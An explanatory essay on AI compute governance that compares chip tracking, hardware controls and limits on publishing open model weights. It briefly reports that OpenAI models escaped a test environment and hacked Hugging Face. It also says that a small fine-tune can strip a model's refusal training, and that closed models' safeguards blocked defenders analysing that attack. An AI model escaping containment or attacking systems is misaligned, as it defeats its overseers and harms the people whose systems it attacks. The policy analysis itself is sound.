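# Chip tracking, compute monitoring and open model weights: how they affect what governments can do about AI later

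## AI chips, model weights and what a regulator needs in order to act

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by running very large calculations on specialised computer chips. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which anyone who holds it can copy. To influence AI, a government can therefore act on the chips, the weights, or what people do with the finished model. Governments are now debating whether to track and monitor AI chips and whether to limit the publication of the strongest models. Their choices have effects today and will also affect which restrictions they could still enforce in a few years.

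Nobody knows yet which restrictions governments will want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. A government can respond by delaying a restriction while keeping it possible. The steps needed to keep it possible depend on how people make and run AI models.

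### Compute, chips and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training produces the weights. The developer repeatedly feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions.

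Training an AI model and running it both use computing power, or compute. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chips in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a processor built for AI work in data centres, reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, so it can do a little under 10^20 FLOP in a day. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would pass that threshold in about twelve days, and one thousand in about four months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

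AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates these totals from company accounts and analysts' reports. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average power consumption. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that one million would let a lab carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

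Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Serving millions of people takes many thousands, and across the industry inference uses more compute than training does. Someone who can get a powerful model's weights and wants only to run a private copy needs far less hardware than the developer who trained it.

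Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can reach the model only through a service such as a chat website. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the weights. This matters to a researcher who wants to reproduce the model, but much less to a regulator, because people can run and alter the model without the data or code.

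### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute gives governments a better way to regulate AI than other inputs do, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rated each input to AI, and the trained model, on all four counts.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
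| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the last row also depends on whether the developer releases the weights. "Medium" excludability may suit a model whose weights stay on the developer's own servers, but it is too high for one that anyone can download.

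Compute is detectable because serious AI work needs thousands of chips in one place, along with power lines and cooling plant. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built on satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. A state with intelligence agencies should be able to find more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can pick out most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single analysis and assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Satellite images also don't show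 what the chips are computing.

Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Two people cannot use the same processing time, and whoever has the chip can cut off others by unplugging it. Export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, rely on this. The United States has used them since 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Information is harder to restrict. Sastry and colleagues recall that in the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

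Anyone can measure compute by counting chips and adding up their speeds, which gives lawmakers a number to write into a statute. That number is only a proxy for what a model can do, and how long any fixed number stays useful is disputed. A more immediate weakness is that the EU, US and British arrangements all rely on developers to report their own compute and include no independent technical means of checking the reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms.

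### The supply chain

An AI chip has two main parts, a logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and both come from very few factories. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. HBM is a set of vertically stacked memory chips that feed the logic die data fast enough to keep it working. Advanced packaging then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most AI chips but depend on other companies to make them.

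Factories print the circuits by lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML has built commercial EUV machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC buys these machines, and Epoch AI estimates that it controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC also does the packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's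 CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

Ownership of the finished chips is only slightly less concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Governments that wanted to follow new chips from factory to data centre would therefore have few companies to deal with. Only a few governments have power over those companies, and other countries have much less leverage.

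The exception is China, which is trying to build the whole supply chain itself. No ASML EUV machine has entered the country since 2019. Chinese factories use older lithography to make chips at the 7-nanometre node, which TSMC reached in 2018; TSMC now produces at 2 nanometres. Forecasts of when China will catch up vary, partly because forecasters are dating different events. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* relays a Reuters report of a prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light but had made no working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial production around the late 2030s; ASML took more than a decade to reach that stage after its first early machines. The specialists Jo (2026) interviewed in South Korea for *China talks up EUV progress,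 but gap with ASML remains wide* were at least as sceptical. In memory, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume.

So the concentration will probably last into the early 2030s, at least for the best chips. But Huawei already runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, on chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and no foreign export licence governs what happens there.

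### A ban in 2029

Suppose that in 2029 a government decides to ban any AI model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Lawyers could draft the ban in weeks, but whether it has any effect would depend on what already exists when it comes into force.

A government that forbids a kind of AI model needs to know who has the chips to train one and who has the models. It also needs some way to see how the chips are being used, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. It needs legal power over the people concerned, including the power to demand information from them. And it needs a means of stopping them that still works, such as a licence it can refuse or a service that someone can switch off. It can lose these abilities later. In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to report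 the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025, ending that source of information.

A government can step in when someone sells AI chips, when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, and when people use it.

Refusing a sale is a simple and strong measure, but it doesn't affect chips already in place. How much that matters depends on how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, roughly five-sixths of the world's AI compute at the start of 2029 would have been sold in 2027 and 2028, so a condition that governments attached to chip sales from now on would cover most of it. The remaining sixth, equal to all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2026, would still be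 enough for a great many training runs.

The condition also has to be one that chipmakers can meet in time. Some proposals would build a meter into each chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, metered chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Even with the shortest development time and only two years for new chips to far outnumber old ones, that would not happen until mid-2030. A register of who buys which chips needs no new hardware and could be ready well before 2029, but it would show only where the chips went, not how they were used.

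The government has an advantage at the training stage because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already log each customer's chip type, hours and power use for billing. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out developers who own their chips. A ban on training also comes too late for any model trained lawfully in 2028.

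A government's options for such a model depend on whether the developer published the weights. If the developer kept the model closed, the government can order the company to withdraw it, which ends the service for every user. If the developer published the weights, no company can withdraw it for everyone. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a developer that publishes its own models, point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later time, but nobody can reverse that decision. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control who has access, watch for abuse or recall a faulty version. It can issue a correction, but only those who choose to install it will benefit.

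The remaining option is to regulate how people use models, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules on use are enough on their own. Copies of a model can run on little hardware in places inspectors don't know about, and some harms take only one user, as in the pathogen example. However, the largest open-weight models still need substantial hardware and skill to run and modify, as Tse and colleagues note, so controlling chips gives governments some control over these models even after publication. That control weakens as chips get faster and engineers learn to fit models into less memory.

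Chips and model weights also age differently. A chip that regulators lose track of in 2027 will eventually wear out, and each year it will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power. A copy of a model's weights downloaded in 2027 will have the same capabilities in 2029.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they release them, which is a reason for caution, but waiting also has drawbacks. While a model stays closed, outside researchers cannot examine its weights, hospitals cannot run it on their own machines with patients' data, and developers in poorer countries cannot adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Withholding weights also does not guarantee that they stay private, since a thief could copy them from the developer's servers and publish them.

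## The view that governments should track chips and limit release of the strongest weights

Some researchers, and to a lesser extent one leading AI company, think the reasons for caution outweigh these drawbacks. They want governments to start controlling AI chips now and to hold back the weights of the most dangerous models, although nobody has yet proved that either step is necessary. They argue that the need to restrict some kind of AI may become clear only shortly before the restriction has to work. The hardware controls that would enforce it take years to build, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. A government that waits for proof may therefore be unable to act on it.

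### Why they would not wait for proof

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, think that building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could plausibly cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that governments should not simply pause later. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, they argue, so governments should set limits well below the level that worries them. Testing helps, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests cannot rule out dangers nobody thought to look for.

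A model is also harder to stop after someone has trained it. Before then, a government has to watch only the organisations with enough chips for the training run. Afterwards, it also has to control everyone who might run the model. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it, and Scher and colleagues expect that controlling its use would require more invasive rules.

This part of the argument supports preparing for a restriction more than imposing one. The need for a restriction may never arise, in which case governments will have paid for the preparations and gained nothing.

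The claim about hardware rests largely on an estimate, cited by Ansari, that chips with a built-in meter would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. If a government waited until January 2029 to commission such chips, they would be in wide use between mid-2034 and early 2037. The estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and assumes that the leading chip firms do the work. In April 2026 Ansari still considered the meters plausible but said they had no working prototype.

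Other controls would be quicker. Al Ramiah and colleagues collect estimates for several of them:

- Chips could stop after a set amount of computing unless the owner obtains a new licence. Existing chips could receive this as a firmware update, a change to their built-in software, within a year.
- Limits on how many chips can work together would take less than a year.
- Locks that keep a trained model from running outside approved hardware would take one to five years.

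The quick options are easier to defeat. Owners could decline the firmware update, as Scher and colleagues note. Limits on connections between chips become less effective as developers learn to train over slow links, and Google DeepMind has already trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that developers previously needed. So a government that had prepared nothing could still impose some controls within a year of deciding to act, but they would mostly work on companies willing to comply.

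Ansari adds a second deadline. Rules on chips are practical while a handful of companies make nearly all of them, and the strongest mechanisms would take about as long to develop and spread as that concentration may last. Supporters of early action see this as a reason to hurry, but it could also lead a sceptic to doubt that the mechanisms will ever cover the chips that matter.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world total. By this reasoning, fast growth in chip sales doesn't reduce the danger, even though new chips soon outnumber old ones. They want governments to find existing chips too, using sales records, inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

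The case for holding back weights is simpler. Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) describes how the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable out of concern about hacking and terrorism. The government allowed it back once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the ban nor the safeguards would have affected copies people had already downloaded. Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable within 6 to 12 months, between January and July 2027, if trends held.

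### Four proposals for a limit on training

The strictest demands come from people who have drafted international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four: one by Scher and colleagues, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues. Aguirre is a physicist who campaigns against the race to build human-level AI. *A Narrow Path* would require all development of the most advanced AI to go through a single international body.

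| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lighter duty above | Rules on processing speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | Over 16 H100-equivalents: monitored sites only |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | None set | 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, as an example |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
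| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: report to a regulator | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, report above 10^18 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a firm ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it only as an example of a ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule, but at that threshold Aguirre asks developers to count and report their compute. Aguirre proposes licences separately, with tiers based on what a system can do.

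Scher and colleagues propose a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand H100s at full speed would reach in about twelve days. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models of 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would forbid training another model on that scale. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The rule on clusters is consistent with these limits, because sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so people with fewer chips could do little that the agreement forbids.

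The ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher, and 100,000 H100s would need nearly four months to reach it. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with that much compute. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would let a single AI system use about 100,000 H100s at once.

The proposals differ this much because their aims differ. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress in general-purpose AI until researchers can show they know how to control it, which could take decades. A compute limit alone would not achieve that, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. They would therefore also ban some research on AI methods, a step they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Aguirre mainly wants to rule out superintelligence. Systems below the cap would need licences, and the most dangerous combinations of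 ability and independence would also be subject to strict liability, which makes a developer liable for harm without proof of fault.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the will to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency between states, and adding the burdensome restrictions later. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

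### Milder versions

Plan A, published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also relies on a deal between the United States and China. Alexander's essay defends it. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. After 2030 both countries would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Developers would instead have to publish the research behind their models, so that others with as much compute could build comparable ones. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to consider this seriously before 2028 or 2029. Until then, Alexander writes, supporters should explain the plan and take "low-risk, reversible steps" that make decisive action possible later.

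IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes of verification technology. This would shorten the lead times without committing anyone to a limit on training.

Anthropic holds only part of this view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement on 27 July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought this would not stop the people most likely to misuse a model, who are unlikely to run legitimate US businesses, or the Chinese military, which could use an unpublished model.

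Amodei asked for three other things. He wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He wanted it to deter large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model cheaply on the output of a stronger one. He also wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He did not ask for location tracking, a register of chips or meters inside them, although officials would struggle to stop smuggling without some knowledge of where chips go.

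The testing rule could keep a particular model's weights private, but Amodei wanted test results to be the basis for judging whether open release adds risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues trust tests less because testers fail to foresee some dangers, so they prefer a limit that applies before training. Testing also has to be worldwide to work, as Amodei acknowledged, so China would have to take part.

### Commercial interest

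Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when governments restrict open ones. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. The suspicion grew when Anthropic was the only leading lab to refuse to sign an industry letter against restrictions on open weights. Amodei replied that protecting US companies from competition "has never been my goal", and welcomed recent industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing.

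Self-interest does not predict positions well here. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and both signed the letter, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports. The treaty proposals would hurt closed-model companies most, since a cap of 10^24 FLOP would end their race to build larger models. But Anthropic's requests favour Anthropic, because chip controls and curbs on distillation would hold back Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The objection therefore matters most for the details, such as who decides which models count as "sufficiently capable" and who runs the tests.

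### The cost of waiting

Aguirre admits that delay would make cures for diseases arrive later, but argues that waiting is less risky than rushing. If humanity waits until it can build advanced AI safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits later, whereas a disaster would be permanent. Aguirre also expects narrower tools, such as systems for medical research, to deliver most of what people want. The argument for waiting is weaker for people who would die during the delay, and a great many would die during a halt of several decades.

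The cost depends heavily on the measure. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year. He also thinks they would move chipmaking from an averagely regulated industry to one of the most regulated. These are one blogger's guesses, but even if the true cost is several times higher, registering chips costs far less than halting training.

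Limiting the release of weights does more harm than tracking chips, and the harm falls on researchers and small developers. Alexander says a ban on new open-weight models would reduce freedom, but suggests the loss may be small because companies may not give models away once training costs $10 billion. If so, the ban would do little harm mainly because companies would withhold those models anyway.

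### Powers built for later

A government could use chip controls meant for an emergency, such as pausing a dangerous training run, to cut off a trade rival. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licences, and their grounds for refusing renewal include new export rules and a chip's move to a prohibited country.

Supporters have several answers. Aguirre would monitor only a few large companies, measuring their computing without access to data or models, and would allow designs that require several authorities to sign each licence. Scher and colleagues compare the danger with that of the present course, on which perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. Alexander compares the rules to those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, though most people never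 notice the rules. He adds that few people objected in January 2026 when the Trump administration, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and certify their physical security.

Scher and colleagues' comparison persuades only those who think superintelligence is near and that a single company would control it. Aguirre's protections are design choices that a government could leave out. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could do much the same with Plan A, banning open weights and dropping the publication requirement that was meant to keep power spread out. This is more likely because single governments can take the early steps, such as registering chips and building licensing systems, while shared control has to wait for an agreement that may never come.

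## The view that governments should control hardware and leave weights open

Some people want governments to control chips and build safeguards into them, but let developers publish their models' weights. They reason that officials can find chips, count them and block their sale, whereas anyone can copy a file. They think a limit on publication would hurt researchers, small companies and poorer countries without keeping dangerous models from people determined to get them.

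In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a detailed case for controlling hardware and leaving weights open. Gomes argues that restricting weights without offering an alternative moves the danger to places where regulators see less of it. Gomes does not claim that open models are safe, and accepts that licences and export controls can sometimes reduce risk.

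### The costs of restricting weights

Gomes starts with a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that companies offered AI chips through public cloud data centres in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of the cloud regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A hospital or ministry in a country without AI chips can run a weak model on ordinary servers or send its data to a foreign company. Open weights give it another option, because someone else has already paid for the training and the smaller models run on hardware it owns. Gomes therefore sees open weights as one of the main ways for poorer countries to have AI they control.

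If rich countries closed off this option, Gomes expects people to turn to unauthorised tools, governments to depend more on foreign clouds, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because neither case involved a limit on weights. The smugglers were evading chip controls, the kind of control Gomes prefers.

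Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not address the real weakness. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training can undo this. Qi and colleagues did it to a closed OpenAI model through the company's customization service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. So keeping weights private does not prevent the attack, but it lets OpenAI screen the examples customers submit, close an account or withdraw the feature, none of which a developer can do once it has published its weights.

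### The industry letter

Companies make a more commercial case. In Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 25 organisations asked US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

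Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX.

The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They say that competition among many suppliers would lower costs, and that customers could keep their data on their own machines and change supplier. They admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

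Supporters of this view also expect openness to improve security, as it did for open-source software, because more people can look for flaws. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its billions of weights. Open weights do let outsiders run experiments that a chat service would not allow.

The best evidence for the security argument comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). When Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American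 Answer to China's Open AI Models*. This is one case, and closed developers could avoid blocking defenders again by relaxing the safeguards for vetted security teams. Attackers can also download the same open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic's Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

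The signatories support only half of Gomes's policy. They ask the government to widen access to compute but do not mention tracking chips or building controls into them. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that runs on its chips. Nvidia would also have to design the controls that Gomes wants.

### Hardware controls as a substitute

Gomes proposes three starting rules for chips that can give a cryptographic proof of their identity and state, known as attestation:

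- Any training run above a set amount of compute would leave a signed record of the compute used and the chips involved.
- Models trained with roughly as much compute as today's strongest would run only as approved copies on attested chips.
- Chips would check in regularly with a licensing authority, and a chip that missed a check would lose some functions.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the rules. To prevent abuse, no single government could switch chips off, a public log would record every enforcement action, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them.

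The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, because anyone who downloads ordinary weights can run them on any machine with enough memory. To tie a model to approved chips, its developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only those chips could unlock them, and users could no longer copy or alter the model freely. Gomes writes that the rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the second rule would do so for the strongest models. For those models, the policy comes close to the limit on open release that it was meant to replace.

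The other two rules leave weights alone but do not cover much of what people do with them. As Gomes notes, free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers, without using a controlled chip. Removing a model's safeguards takes far too little compute to require a record. Gomes would also cap the amount of work that chips can do without attestation. That could hinder a criminal group running thousands of copies of a model to search for software flaws, but it would not hinder someone asking a single copy how to make a pathogen.

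Older chips cause a similar problem, since most of them would stay outside the scheme until they wore out. Gomes replies that governments need to control only the new supply, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries stopped production and accepted that old equipment would remain in use for years. That worked because the damage depended on total emissions, which fell as the old equipment disappeared. Some dangers from AI, such as training a more powerful model or running very many copies, also depend on total compute. For these, controls on new chips could eventually replace limits on weights. But one person's misuse of a published model does not depend on the total, because a few old chips are enough.

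### Weights already copied abroad

The main objection to this view is that once weights are published, people in other countries can run them on hardware that one government's rules do not cover. Suppose the United States required controls in every AI chip its companies sold from 2030. A model published in 2027 would still run on older chips anywhere in the world, and on chips that China designs and makes itself.

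Gomes replies that so few companies design and make the best chips that a condition on their sale would bind buyers everywhere, including hostile ones. Gomes would encourage manufacturers to take part by loosening export controls on chips with the safeguards built in. The plan works only while foreign buyers have no good alternative. Gomes also cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allied countries may avoid chips that someone else can switch off remotely.

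Supporters of open weights also reply that limits on weights stop at the border too. A US ban on publishing weights would bind US developers, but Chinese developers already supply much of the demand. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. If American companies stopped publishing, many users would probably switch to Chinese models.

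This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China, which Scher and colleagues and the supporters of Plan A want. Neither reply helps with copies that people already have. Hardware controls could limit large-scale use of those copies, but only after new chips had replaced most of the old ones.

### The US government's position

The Trump administration adopted a mild version of both parts of this view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The administration wrote that the decision to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should support open models. Its reasons were much the same as those in the industry letter a year later, and it also saw a strategic advantage in American models becoming a global standard.

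The plan directs the Commerce Department to "explore" location verification, which means checking where a chip is after its sale, but sets no requirement or deadline. These checks are meant to keep chips out of hostile countries and cannot show which model a chip is running. The plan therefore supports open weights and may help enforce export controls, but it lacks the hardware safeguards that Gomes proposes in exchange for openness.

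The US government's support for open models became less certain in 2026. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). In August, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models did not cover open ones, but people familiar with the discussions told the Daily Signal that it might later. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the framework should cover open models because developers should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

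Some members of Congress want to promote American open models. On 1 September 2026 a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models and publish comparisons with models from hostile countries. The department would also assess those foreign models for risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The office mentions no such assessment for American models, although an American model with the same abilities would be just as useful to someone building a weapon.

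### Conditions on release

Other proposals would let developers publish strong models that had first passed a test. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, proposed that leading AI companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, Congress would give the companies the protection they want from competition law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models.

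The evaluation would give a government a check before weights become public, which the Action Plan lacks. But it would cover only companies that wanted the legal protection, and a promised schedule would pressure the evaluators to approve models on time. The releases would also have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals trying to copy the companies' methods. The Institute believes such models are possible but admits that the range is narrow. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking tasks. A competitive American release would therefore have to be about as good at hacking as the best closed models were a few months earlier.

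*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes release in tiers, with more open access as the evidence of safety improves and full publication only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. A ban, by contrast, applies however well a model does in tests, and free release lets the developer decide alone, with no duty to test. Passing the tests would allow a company to publish under the tiered proposal, whereas the Manhattan Institute's trade would require it to. Tiered release has some official history in the United States, where NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Action Plan asks to promote open models, had earlier recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

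Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed its own stages for releasing a model. According to SmarterX, access would start with a service that the developer monitors, widen only when the evidence supported it, and end with published weights.

Tiers can work only if the same test applies to every developer. Özcan and colleagues point out that no common standard exists, and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Governments would need the legal power to stop a release, which a policy of leaving weights open would not give them.

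Evidence from the early stages is also an imperfect guide to the last, when the weights are published. The developer can then no longer oversee how the model is used, and users can remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it. A model that has behaved well for a year as a monitored service may behave differently once anyone can alter it. Before the final stage is approved, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model could then do.

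## The view that governments should regulate harmful uses, not chips or weights

Supporters of the first two views disagree about weights but agree that governments should control chips. A looser group of critics doubts that controlling chips is a good approach. They would rather punish people who do harm with AI, find out who is buying chips, and prepare society for attacks.

Many proponents of this view were writing against the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. Few proponents hold every part of the view. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, opposes compulsory tracking but promises to comply with export controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in November 2026 against restricting open models and did not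 discuss chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on chips alone will fail, but recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers. The full case therefore combines arguments from people who disagree about what governments should do.

### Where a chip is and who is using it

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of an AI chip in a server in Singapore, which would have the same location whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer may not need to move a chip at all, since foreign rivals can rent computing power from American cloud companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

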